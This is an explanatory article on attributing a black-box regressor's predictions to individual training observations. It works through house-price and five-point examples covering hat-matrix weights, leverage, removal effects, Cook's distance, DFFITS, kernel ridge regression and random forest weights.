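# Explaining a black-box regressor's predictions by individual observations

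## What does it mean to explain a regression prediction by observations?

A regressor is a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house, rather than a category. Its builders fit it to observations, which are past cases with known inputs and measured outcomes. Explaining a prediction by observations means giving each of these cases a score for how much it matters to the result. Most explanation methods instead score the inputs, such as a house's floor area or year of construction. "Observation attribution" is an umbrella term for the approach that scores observations, which has roots in the statistics of the 1970s and which researchers now pursue under several names, including instance attribution, training data attribution and observation-specific explanation.

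### A predicted house price

Suppose an estate agent wants to price an unsold house, the query. The training set is a table of past sales. Each row is a training observation that records one house's floor area, year of construction, neighbourhood and sale price. The agent's regressor is a small regression tree, which sorts houses into groups, called leaves, by a few yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Its prediction for any house is the average sale price of the training houses in the same leaf. The query falls into a leaf with four past sales, at 200, 210, 230 and 320 thousand dollars, so the predicted price is their average, 240 thousand dollars.

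The tree's fitted value for each of the four sold houses is also 240. A residual is the measured outcome minus the fitted value, so the most expensive house has a residual of 320 − 240 = 80.

Because the prediction is an average, it splits into parts with nothing left over. As a weighted sum over all $n$ training outcomes it reads

$$\hat{y} = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_n y_n$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1/4 for each house in the leaf and zero for every other house in the table. An observation's contribution is its weight times its outcome. The four houses contribute 50, 52.5, 57.5 and 80 thousand dollars, which add up to 240.

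A tree that small is easy to read, but models that predict better are harder to follow. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, and gradient boosting adds trees in sequence, fitting each to the residuals left by the earlier ones. The book chapter *Explaining Models and Predictions* compares a linear model with a random forest on home sales in Ames, Iowa. The forest is more accurate, but it is a black box, a model whose workings nobody can read directly. In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia and de França (2024) collect several competing definitions of "black box", including a component that reveals nothing of its design, a model with an open design that is too complex to understand, and a proprietary product. They admit that the label is partly subjective, since even a linear model can be called a black box if it has enough features.

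How much access the explainer has to the model matters more in practice. Sometimes the explainer can compute the output for any input but knows nothing else about the model. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) calls this "query access". A homeowner typing details into a valuation website has this kind of access. The website's builders also have the training data and the fitted parameters, so they can delete a sale, refit the model and see how the price changes. Nobody can run that check with predictions alone, so a score based only on predictions can describe the finished function and which points determine it, but not how a given sale affected it during training.

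### Columns and rows

Geertsema and Lu (2023) note in *AXIL* that a data table has two dimensions. Feature attribution scores the columns, and observation attribution scores the rows. For the query house, a feature attribution might credit 30 thousand dollars of the predicted price to the floor area, while an observation attribution credits 80 thousand to the sale of one particular house.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a prediction by the data's columns, or features. LIME makes many altered copies of the query, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the query. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only the black box's predictions, so it applies to any classifier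 or regressor.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which scores features for a single prediction. Each score is a Shapley value from game theory, which is the change in output when a feature joins a subset of the others, averaged over all such subsets. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at 15 or 20 inputs for most problems, and people approximate the scores when there are more. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and Lemhadri and colleagues point out that they are sensitive to which baseline the user picks.

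LIME uses a kernel and a surrogate, both of which also appear in observation methods. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity as a number. LIME measures closeness with the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the inputs and $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity fades. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs a distance $\sigma$ apart have about 0.37, and inputs $2\sigma$ apart have about 0.02. A surrogate is a simpler model that is fitted to the black box's predictions and interpreted in its place. LIME's surrogate is a linear model, but a surrogate can also be a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each training observation, so that each coefficient belongs to a row of the table rather than a column.

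LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which cover one prediction at a time, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that fidelity near the query does not imply fidelity elsewhere, because a feature that matters globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. A row's importance can also vary from one prediction to another. The sale at 320 has a weight of 1/4 in the prediction for every house that lands in its leaf and no weight in any other prediction, so it can strongly affect one client's valuation and have no effect on most others in the city.

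The word "instance" has two meanings in these literatures. For Ribeiro and colleagues, and in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, the instance is the query, such as a patient whose risk score a doctor wants to understand through age, sex and smoking habits. In *Influential Instances*, a chapter of another textbook, and in what Geertsema and Lu call instance attribution, the instance is a training observation that receives credit for the prediction. So an "instance-level explanation" of a house price could be a list of rooms and square metres or a list of other houses. "Observation" is almost as ambiguous, since *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration* uses it for the query too.

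Whether columns or rows are more useful depends a good deal on the shape of the table. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, work with macroeconomic data, where a coefficient means very little among 150 correlated variables. The rows are few, and each is a quarter whose history economists know, so an analyst can say that a forecast of high inflation draws heavily on data from the 1970s. They concede that the same route "leads nowhere" in some settings, such as large cross-sectional datasets. In one such dataset, a city's 100,000 house sales, the rows have no natural order and the raw list of weights is about as unreadable as the model. *Influential Instances* works around this by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the influence scores from the features, which shows what kind of observation is influential.

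### Four aims

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists three components of any attribution: the model behaviour to explain, the training entities that get credit, and the measure of influence. For a regressor, the behaviour is usually a prediction and the entities are usually single observations. Methods differ in how they measure influence because they serve different purposes.

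Some people want to decompose a prediction into past outcomes, as with the four houses. Geertsema and Lu give an exact decomposition for gradient boosting with squared-error loss, and *LGB+* (2026) applies their algorithm to an unemployment forecast from near the trough of the Great Recession to see which past quarters contributed to it. Such a decomposition can be most informative when a forecast fails. All the models that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested underpredicted US inflation for the third quarter of 2020, some of them forecasting −5% when the actual figure was 4.5%. The weights showed that the models erred because they relied disproportionately on the Great Recession, above all the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also dropped sharply.

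An observation's contribution does not show how the prediction would change without that observation. If we delete the sale at 320 and keep the tree's groups as they are, the prediction falls to the average of the other three, about 213. The sale contributed 80, but removing it lowers the prediction by only 27, because the other three weights grow from 1/4 to 1/3 and make up most of the difference. A tree refitted without that sale might also group the houses differently, which could change the removal effect. *Influential Instances* defines influence by this kind of deletion and refitting, which is slow. For a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 observations, the chapter estimates that it would take almost three years. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides methods into those that retrain on various subsets of the data and those that use gradients to estimate what retraining would have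 done. Methods can also measure changes in something other than the predicted value. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of observations by how much more uncertain the model becomes at the query without them.

A third group of authors looks for a small set of observations that represents the model. *Observation-specific explanations through scattered data approximation* (Ghidini, Multerer and colleagues, 2024) uses a kernel surrogate to find one. The surrogate needed only 36 of 1,000 simulated points to reproduce a quadratic function almost perfectly. Under this aim, redundancy counts against an observation. Of two nearly identical houses, one may be selected with a high score and the other get zero, even if deleting either from the training set would have had the same effect.

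The most practical aim is to find errors in the data. Suppose a clerk swapped two digits and the house listed at 320 really sold for 230. Correcting the price would lower the prediction by the error times the weight, 90 × 1/4 = 22.5, to 217.5. *Influential Instances* recommends checking the most influential observations first, since errors in them distort predictions the most. A high score doesn't prove there is a mistake, because the house may have sold for more due to a feature missing from the table, such as a river view.

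All three numbers for that sale (80, 27 and 22.5) are correct, but they measure different changes. If people call any of them "the influence" of the sale without saying which change it measures, they can end up in a disagreement they can't resolve.

### What a numerical output adds

All three of those numbers are in thousands of dollars, which is an advantage over classification. A classifier's output is often an abstract score, so people tend to use its attributions as a heatmap or a ranking. Letzgus and colleagues argue that an explanation of a regressor should keep the unit of the prediction, and that the scores should sum to the prediction, a property they call conservation. They note that anyone can achieve conservation by rescaling the scores, but the rescaled scores are still unlikely to reflect real contributions.

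They also insist on a reference value. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900. If the selling price is measured from zero, each bidder gets roughly half the credit for it. If the seller would not have sold below 1,000, the quantity of interest is the 100 above that, and only the first bidder contributes to it.

Letzgus and colleagues are writing about features, but the point carries over to observations whenever the weights sum to one, as they do for the tree and, by a result of Geertsema and Lu, for boosting with squared-error loss. For any reference value $c$,

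$$\hat{y} - c = w_1(y_1 - c) + \dots + w_n(y_n - c).$$

The sale at 320 accounts for a third of the predicted price when contributions are measured from zero. If the average house in the city sells for 180, the prediction is 60 above average, and the four contributions to that gap are 5, 7.5, 12.5 and 35. The 35 comes from the sale at 320, which now accounts for well over half. The second set of figures is more useful to an owner who wonders why the house is worth more than most, because the first mostly reflects what an average house costs.

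### From influence diagnostics to a 2024 definition

Statisticians developed many of these methods before black-box models. *Concept Influence* traces influence functions, which estimate the effect of slightly changing an observation's weight in the fit, to work by Hampel in 1974. Cook's distance, which measures how much a linear model's predictions change when one observation is removed, dates from 1977. In 1978, Hoaglin and Welsch published a paper on the hat matrix, which contains the observation weights of a linear regression. Analysts used these methods as diagnostics to check whether a regression depended on a single observation.

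Work on case-based explanation in the 2000s aimed instead to convince users by showing them a real precedent. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, explained a neural network that predicted blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. Their system retrieved from the training data a man of 70 kg who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a measured level of 21. It added a note that the longer time and the smaller amount both lower the level. To choose this case, the system fitted a local linear surrogate around the query, much as LIME would eleven years later, and used the coefficients to weight the features in its search for a neighbour. The result is an analogy that is easy to follow, but the procedure does not measure whether the network's prediction depended on that man's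 data at all.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang used influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, to identify the training points most responsible for a prediction in modern models, including convolutional neural networks. The exact weights for boosting followed in 2023. In 2024, Ghidini and colleagues formally defined "observation-specific explanations" as a set of non-negative scores $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$, one per observation, each proportional to that observation's importance for the model.

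Ghidini and colleagues present this as a new class of explanation, which seems too strong. Cook's distance already fits the wording of their definition, since it assigns one non-negative number to each observation and concerns a whole model. The definition also contains no query, so the scores are global, and the scores have no signs or units, so they cannot sum to a predicted price. The novelty lies more in how the scores are computed, using the inputs and the black box's predictions, without training outcomes and without refitting it.

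## How does one observation move a linear regression?

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. For such a model an analyst can calculate an observation's weight, its contribution and its removal effect exactly, from a single fit. Five made-up observations are enough to show how. Their inputs are x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their outcomes are y = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The first four lie exactly on the line y = x, while the fifth lies far to the right and well below that line. The least-squares line through all five is

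$$\hat{y} = 1.68 + 0.28x,$$

which is much flatter than the line through the first four. At the query x = 5 it predicts 3.08.

### The prediction as a weighted sum

Let $x_i$ be the vector of inputs for observation $i$, with a 1 in first place for the intercept. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, where $p$ is the number of coefficients (here $n = 5$ and $p = 2$). The least-squares coefficients are $b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$, where $y$ is the list of outcomes and the prime marks a transpose. The prediction at a query $x$ is $x'b$, and multiplying this out gives one term per observation:

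$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = x'(X'X)^{-1}x_i.$$

No outcome appears in the formula for the weights, so they depend only on the inputs and the query. With a single input variable, the formula reduces to

$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})(x - \bar{x})}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean input. The first term gives every observation an equal share in the average outcome, which fixes the height of the line at $\bar{x}$. The second term comes from the slope.

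In the example, the mean input is 4 and the sum in the denominator is 50, so at x = 5 the fifth observation has a weight of 1/5 + (6 × 1)/50 = 0.32. The five weights are 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.32, and they sum to one, as they do in any linear regression with an intercept. Multiplying them by the outcomes gives contributions of 0.14, 0.32, 0.54, 0.80 and 1.28, which add up to 3.08.

These weights do not measure similarity. The observation at x = 4 is the closest to the query and has a weight of 0.20, but the one at x = 10, five times as far away, has a weight of 0.32. In the small tree for house prices, only houses in the query's own leaf had any weight, whereas every observation helps determine a straight line's two coefficients, wherever the query is. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) describe the prediction as a weighted average of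 all the outcomes, though some weights can be negative. The weights also become more unequal as the query moves away from the mean input. When the query is at the mean, x = 4, all five weights equal 0.20 and the prediction is the average outcome, 2.8.

### The hat matrix and leverage

If the queries are the training inputs themselves, the weights form a square table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns:

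$$H = X(X'X)^{-1}X', \qquad \hat{y} = Hy.$$

This is the hat matrix, which turns the outcomes $y$ into the fitted values $\hat{y}$ ("y-hat"). Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of outcome $j$ in fitted value $i$. Each diagonal entry is a leverage $h_i$, the weight of outcome $i$ in its own fitted value. In the example, the leverages are 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92. If the fifth outcome rose by 1, the fitted line would rise by 0.92 at x = 10.

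Leverages always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any observation with more than twice the average leverage. Here that threshold is 0.8, and only the fifth observation exceeds it. They also show that each leverage equals the sum of the squared weights in its row. The fifth observation's leverage is 0.92, and its own weight contributes 0.92² = 0.846 of that, leaving only 0.074 for the squares of the other four weights. A leverage close to 1 therefore means the other observations have little effect on the fit at that point.

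With one input variable, a high-leverage observation is easy to see on a plot because it lies far from the mean. With several, each of its values may be ordinary and only their combination unusual. Altman and Krzywinski (2016), in *Analyzing outliers*, give the example of a person who weighs 55 kg and is 185 cm tall. Hoaglin and Welsch modelled the strength of ten wooden beams from their specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 was not extreme in either variable but had the highest leverage, 0.604, because it lay apart from the band formed by the other beams. High leverage is a sign of sparse data around an observation, though distance from the centre also matters.

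Leverage also explains why residuals can be misleading. The fitted value at x = 10 is 4.48, so the fifth observation has a residual of only −0.48. The residuals of the other four are −0.96, −0.24, 0.48 and 1.20. The largest belongs to the observation at x = 4, which lies exactly in line with its three neighbours, so an analyst who checked the largest residual first would start with the wrong observation. The fifth observation pulls the line towards itself, which leaves most of the error to the others. If the noise in the outcomes has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, the variance of a residual is $\sigma^2(1 - h_i)$, which for the fifth observation is only 8% of the noise variance.

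### The exact effect of removal

With least squares, an analyst can find a removal effect without refitting the line, because adding an observation that lies exactly on a fitted line does not change that line. Suppose we delete observation $i$, fit a new line to the rest, and then put the observation back with the new line's prediction at $x_i$ as its outcome. Fitting again would give the same new line. Deleting an observation therefore has the same effect as changing its outcome to the value predicted by the line fitted without it.

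Let $d_i$ be the measured outcome minus the value predicted by the others. Deletion amounts to lowering $y_i$ by $d_i$, which changes the prediction at any query $x$ by $-w_i(x)\,d_i$. At $x_i$ itself the weight is $h_i$, so the line there moves by $-h_i d_i$. The ordinary residual $e_i$ is what remains of the gap when the observation takes part in the fit, so $e_i = d_i - h_i d_i$, or $d_i = e_i/(1 - h_i)$. Substituting this gives the removal formula:

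$$\hat{y}_{(-i)}(x) - \hat{y}(x) = -\frac{w_i(x)\,e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original fit. Hoaglin and Welsch give the same result for the change in the coefficients, which determines the change in the prediction at any query.

For the fifth observation, $d_5$ = −0.48/0.08 = −6, because the regression fitted to the other four predicts 10 at x = 10 and the measured outcome is 4. At x = 5 the formula gives a change of −0.32 × (−6) = 1.92, so removing this observation raises the prediction from 3.08 to 5.00, which is on the line y = x. The table lists the results for all five observations at this query.

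| x | y | Leverage | Residual | Weight at x = 5 | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | −0.96 | 0.14 | 0.14 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.54 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.92 | −0.48 | 0.32 | 1.28 | +1.92 |

The contribution and the removal effect can differ in sign as well as size. The fifth observation contributes 1.28 to the prediction, but removing it raises the prediction. Its contribution is positive because its outcome, 4, and its weight are both positive. The removal effect depends on how that outcome compares with what the other observations would predict. Removal effects also don't add up to the prediction, because each comes from a different refit.

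The average of the values in a tree's leaf is the least-squares fit of a constant, so the formula also applies to the house-price example. For the sale at 320 thousand dollars, it gives −(1/4 × 80)/(3/4) ≈ −27, the same drop as before.

Dividing by $1 - h_i$ multiplies the fifth observation's effect by 12.5 and the fourth's by only 1.25. First-order estimates of the effect of removing an observation omit this factor, so they are least reliable for high-leverage observations. The formula is undefined when an observation's leverage is exactly 1. Hoaglin and Welsch describe such a model as dedicating one parameter to a single observation. A well-known example is the last of four small data sets by the statistician Frank Anscombe, in which ten of the eleven observations share one value of x. The slope depends entirely on the eleventh, and without it there is no unique line to fit.

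### One observation at three queries

An observation's leverage and residual are the same for every query, but its weight and the effect of removing it vary with the query. At x = 2, the fifth observation has a weight of 1/5 + (6 × (−2))/50 = −0.04. If its outcome were higher, the line would be higher to the right of x = 2.33 and slightly lower to the left. Deleting the observation moves the prediction at x = 2 from 2.24 to 2.00, a change of −0.24. At x = 10, its weight is 0.92, and deleting it moves the prediction from 4.48 to 10.

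The fifth observation has zero weight at x = 7/3 (about 2.33), where the lines fitted with and without it cross, so deleting it doesn't change the prediction there.

The most important observation can differ from one prediction to another. At x = 2, the observation at x = 1 has both the largest weight, 0.32, and the largest removal effect. Deleting it raises the prediction by 0.32 × 0.96/0.62 ≈ 0.50, about twice the change from deleting the fifth observation.

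### Outliers, high leverage and influence

Statisticians distinguish between outliers, high-leverage observations, and influential observations. *Unusual and Influential Data*, another set of lecture notes, defines an outlier in simple regression as an observation whose outcome is unusual given its input. A high-leverage observation has an unusual input or combination of inputs, whatever its outcome. An influential observation is one whose removal noticeably changes the fit. The removal formula shows that a large change usually requires both a fair amount of leverage and a residual that is not close to zero.

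The observation at x = 4 has the largest residual but the lowest leverage. It lies at the mean input, so deleting it leaves the slope at 0.28 and lowers the whole line by 0.30. Altman and Krzywinski show the same pattern in simulated heights and weights of eleven people. Subtracting 3 kg from the weight of the person of average height hardly changed the slope of the fitted line, whereas subtracting 3 kg from the tallest person's weight reduced the slope from 0.70 to 0.57. The sum of squared residuals was larger in the first case (13.8 against 12.8) because the line moved less toward the changed point.

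An observation can also have high leverage and no removal effect. If the fifth outcome were 10 instead of 4, all five observations would lie on y = x. The fifth observation's leverage would still be 0.92, but its residual would be zero, so deleting it would not move the line. It would, however, make the estimated slope less certain. The variance of the estimated slope is $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of the inputs' squared distances from their mean. That sum is 50 with the observation and 5 without it, so deletion would make the variance ten times as large. The removal effect doesn't reflect this because it measures only how far the prediction moves. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, compare helpful observations of this kind to a "crucial experiment".

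Whether the actual fifth observation is an outlier depends on which residual one uses. A different set of notes from Carnegie Mellon University defines an outlier as a point with a large residual, and the observation's residual from the line fitted to all five points, −0.48, is not large in this data set. Its residual from the line through the other four is −6, which is very large given that those four fit their line perfectly. The second residual is more useful here because the observation has pulled the first line toward itself. Hoaglin and Welsch likewise recommend a studentized residual, which divides $d_i$ by an estimate of its standard error from a fit without observation $i$.

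None of this determines whether to keep the fifth observation. Its outcome of 4 may be a typing error, or the true relationship may level off after x = 4, in which case this observation is the only evidence of the change. Both explanations fit the five observations equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data. Altman and Krzywinski advise against simply deleting an outlier unless it clearly comes from a mistake in the experiment. They add that an influential high-leverage observation may indicate that a linear model is adequate only over a smaller range of inputs.

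### Cook's distance and DFFITS

Residual and leverage are two numbers per observation, and it is not obvious how to rank observations by both. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them into one. Cook's distance is

$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1 - h_i}},$$

where $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n - p$. The first factor is large for outliers and the second for high-leverage observations. The result measures how far the whole set of coefficients moves when observation $i$ is absent, relative to the uncertainty in those coefficients.

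Cook illustrates the trade-off with four hypothetical observations that have the same Cook's distance. Their values of $t_i$ are 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20, and their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With three coefficients and 27 observations, removing any one of them would move the estimates to the edge of their 95% confidence region, the set of coefficient values compatible with the data at that level. The last two could count as outliers, while the first two have unremarkable residuals and matter mainly because of their inputs.

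An example with real data in the same paper models US employment from 1947 to 1962 using six economic variables. The year with the largest $t_i$ was 1956 and the year with the highest leverage was 1962, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, which is a plausible reason for an unusual year, although Cook's distance does not measure causes.

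In the five-point example, $s^2$ is 0.96 and the Cook's distances are 0.47, 0.02, 0.04, 0.23 and 17.25. Altman and Krzywinski treat values above $4/n$, here 0.8, as high. Cook prefers to convert the distance into a confidence level. Deleting the fifth observation moves the coefficients to the edge of about the 98% confidence region. By Cook's standard, no single deletion in an uncomplicated analysis should move them beyond about the 10% region.

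DFFITS, short for "difference in fits", concerns the prediction at the observation's own input. Welsch and Kuh start from the fitted value with the observation minus the value without it, which they call DFFIT:

$$\mathrm{DFFIT}_i = \frac{h_i e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

For the fifth observation, this difference is 4.48 − 10 = −5.52. DFFITS divides it by $s_{(-i)}\sqrt{h_i}$, an estimate of the fitted value's standard error, where $s_{(-i)}$ comes from a fit without observation $i$. DFFITS is −1.14 for the first observation and 0.91 for the fourth. It is undefined for the fifth because the other four lie exactly on a line, so $s_{(-i)}$ is zero. With a little scatter in those four, the value would be finite but very large in magnitude. DFFITS has a sign, which Cook's distance loses by squaring, but otherwise the two contain much the same information.

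Statisticians went on to propose so many such measures that Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) called the number bewildering in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*. Chatterjee and Hadi worked out how the measures relate to one another and concluded that three of them, together with some graphs, are enough. Hoaglin and Welsch were wary of combining leverages and studentized residuals at all and preferred to look at them separately.

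Neither summary is quite right for explaining a single prediction. Cook's distance also equals the sum of the squared changes in all $n$ fitted values, divided by $ps^2$. When we delete the fifth observation, the squared changes sum to 33.12, and 30.47 of that comes from the fitted value at the observation's own location, x = 10. This 92% share equals the observation's leverage, and the same identity holds for every observation. So the Cook's distance of a high-leverage observation mostly reflects the change at its own location, which may be far from the query.

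Cook's paper already contains a version for a chosen query. It divides the squared change in the prediction at $x$ by the estimated variance of that prediction:

$$D_i(x) = \frac{\left(\hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}_{(-i)}(x)\right)^2}{s^2\, x'(X'X)^{-1}x}.$$

For the fifth observation this gives 0.21 at x = 2, 17.5 at x = 5 and 34.5 at x = 10. Cook proves that the value is highest at the observation's own input, where it equals $pD_i$. An analyst who finds a negligible value there can skip the check at other queries. The bound applies only to changes measured against the prediction's uncertainty, which also grows with distance from the data. In the units of the outcome, the change can be larger elsewhere. Deleting the fifth observation moves the prediction at x = 20 from 7.28 to 20, and this change of 12.72 is more than twice the change at x = 10.

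### Observations that mask each other

All of these measures delete one observation at a time, which can hide the effect of a group. Suppose the data contain a second observation with x = 10 and y = 4. The line through all six is 1.75 + 0.25x, and the prediction at x = 5 is 3.00. Deleting either copy restores the original five observations and moves the prediction only to 3.08, because the remaining copy still pulls the line toward the same point. Deleting both moves it to 5.00. The leverage of each copy is also only 0.48, below the threshold of twice the average.

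Welsch and Kuh were aware of this problem and suggested calculating the correlations between residuals from the hat matrix and looking for strong ones. In the six-point example, the residuals of the two copies have a correlation of −0.92, and no other pair has one stronger than −0.47. Deleting the worst observation, recalculating and repeating does not fully solve the problem, because in a case like this no single deletion looks serious enough to start with. Testing every group takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 observations already form 499,500 pairs.

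## Which black boxes allow a prediction to be split exactly into training outcomes?

A least-squares prediction can be split exactly because it is linear in the training outcomes, meaning that it is a sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its own weight. Other models' predictions can also be linear in the outcomes, even if they curve or jump as the inputs change. This is true of kernel ridge regression, and of random forests and gradient boosting with squared-error loss if the trees' groupings of observations are held fixed. It is not true of an ordinary neural network, although its last layer can be used to approximate the split.

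### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i'b)^2 + \lambda\, b'b,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is $b = (X'X + \lambda I)^{-1}X'y$, with $I$ the identity matrix. It can also take a form with one row per observation. The products $X'(XX' + \lambda I)$ and $(X'X + \lambda I)X'$ are equal, since both expand to $X'XX' + \lambda X'$. Multiplying by the two inverses gives $b = X'(XX' + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, and the prediction becomes

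$$\hat{y}(x) = x'X'(XX' + \lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The inputs now appear only in inner products between pairs of observations. An inner product is a crude measure of similarity, and kernel ridge regression replaces it with a kernel. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of training observations and $k(x)$ the list of the query's similarities to each of them. Then

$$\hat{y}(x) = k(x)'(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad w(x)' = k(x)'(K + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

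The replacement is equivalent to running ridge regression on a very large, sometimes infinite, set of transformed inputs without computing them explicitly. Even for plain ridge regression, the second form can require less computation. The macroeconomic data of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues have 1,732 regressors and only 252 quarters, so the matrix to invert is much smaller with one row per quarter than with one row per regressor.

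For the five observations from the least-squares example (inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4), the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives weights of 0.05, −0.01, −0.35, 0.96 and 0.002 at the query x = 5. The prediction is 2.80. The observation at x = 10 had the largest weight under least squares, 0.32, but has almost none here because it is too far from the query.

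The weights still do not measure similarity. The observation at x = 3 has a similarity of 0.37 to the query but a weight of −0.35, because the factor $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$ accounts for how closely the training observations resemble one another. The observation at x = 4 lies between x = 3 and the query, so the outcome at x = 3 mostly serves as evidence about the slope. A higher outcome at x = 3 would mean a smaller rise from 3 to 4, and therefore a lower prediction at 5. The five weights sum to 0.65 because the penalty pulls the prediction towards zero. Analysts usually standardise the outcomes first, so that the penalty pulls the prediction towards the average outcome.

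The removal formula for least squares also applies here if the kernel and $\lambda$ stay the same. Adding an observation that lies exactly on the fitted curve does not change the penalised fit, so the earlier argument holds without modification.

The same prediction has a second exact split, into the sum of each $\alpha_i$ times the query's similarity to observation $i$, where $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$. Each $\alpha_i$ is that observation's residual divided by $\lambda$. The observation at x = 4 contributes 2.93 in this split, compared with 0.96 × 4 ≈ 3.82 in the split by outcomes. Both splits add up to 2.80, so an exact sum does not determine a unique split. Changing any one outcome can change every $\alpha_i$ but does not change the outcome weights. Only the outcome weights measure how much the prediction changes when one outcome changes by one unit.

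### Random forests

A random forest fits each tree to its own bootstrap sample, a random draw from the training set with replacement, so some observations appear several times in a tree's sample and others not at all. A tree predicts the average outcome of the sampled observations in the query's leaf, and the forest averages its trees. An average of averages is still a weighted sum of outcomes, with weights

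$$w_j(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_j(t)\,\mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ is in the query's leaf in tree } t\,]}{m_t(x)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $c_j(t)$ is the number of times observation $j$ appears in the sample of tree $t$, and $m_t(x)$ is the total number of draws in the query's leaf.

Suppose a forest that predicts house prices has two trees. In the first tree, the query shares a leaf with the four sales from the earlier example, at 200, 210, 230 and 320 thousand dollars. In the second, it shares a leaf with the sales at 230 and 320 and a third at 260. The trees predict 240 and 270, so the forest predicts 255. The sale at 320 has a weight of (1/4 + 1/3)/2 = 7/24 and contributes about 93 thousand dollars. If the sale at 260 had appeared twice in its tree's sample, its weight in that tree would have been 2/4 instead of 1/3.

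These weights are never negative and sum to one, so a forest cannot predict a price above its highest training outcome. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare the weights to an investor's portfolio in which the forest cannot take a short position. When conditions are the opposite of those in a past recession, a linear model can give that recession a negative weight, treating good times as the reverse of bad times, while a forest can only ignore it.

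When the query is itself a training observation, analysts prefer the forest's out-of-bag prediction, which averages only the trees whose samples left that observation out, because the other trees were trained on its outcome. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two observations as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Weighting the training outcomes by these proximities does not reproduce the forest's predictions, because his definition includes trees trained on the query and counts a leaf shared by two observations the same as one shared by fifty.

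Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, corrected both faults. Their proximity uses only the trees that left the query out, counts only observations that those trees trained on, and divides by the number of such observations in the leaf. They prove that the weighted sum then equals the out-of-bag prediction. To do so, they write that prediction as an average of leaf averages and swap the order of the two sums. They also tested the corresponding result for classification on 19 datasets. On one dataset of sonar readings, the forest misclassified 16.9% of the out-of-bag cases. A vote weighted by the new proximities had the same error rate, while a vote weighted by Breiman's proximities had one that differed by 14.5 percentage points.

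*Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) applies such weights, with explicit repeat counts, to US corporate bond prices. Many bonds trade less than once a day, so the forest estimates a bond's price from trades in other bonds. Across 50 randomly sampled test trades, about 500 of the 7,500 training trades were enough, on average, to approximate the forest's prediction.

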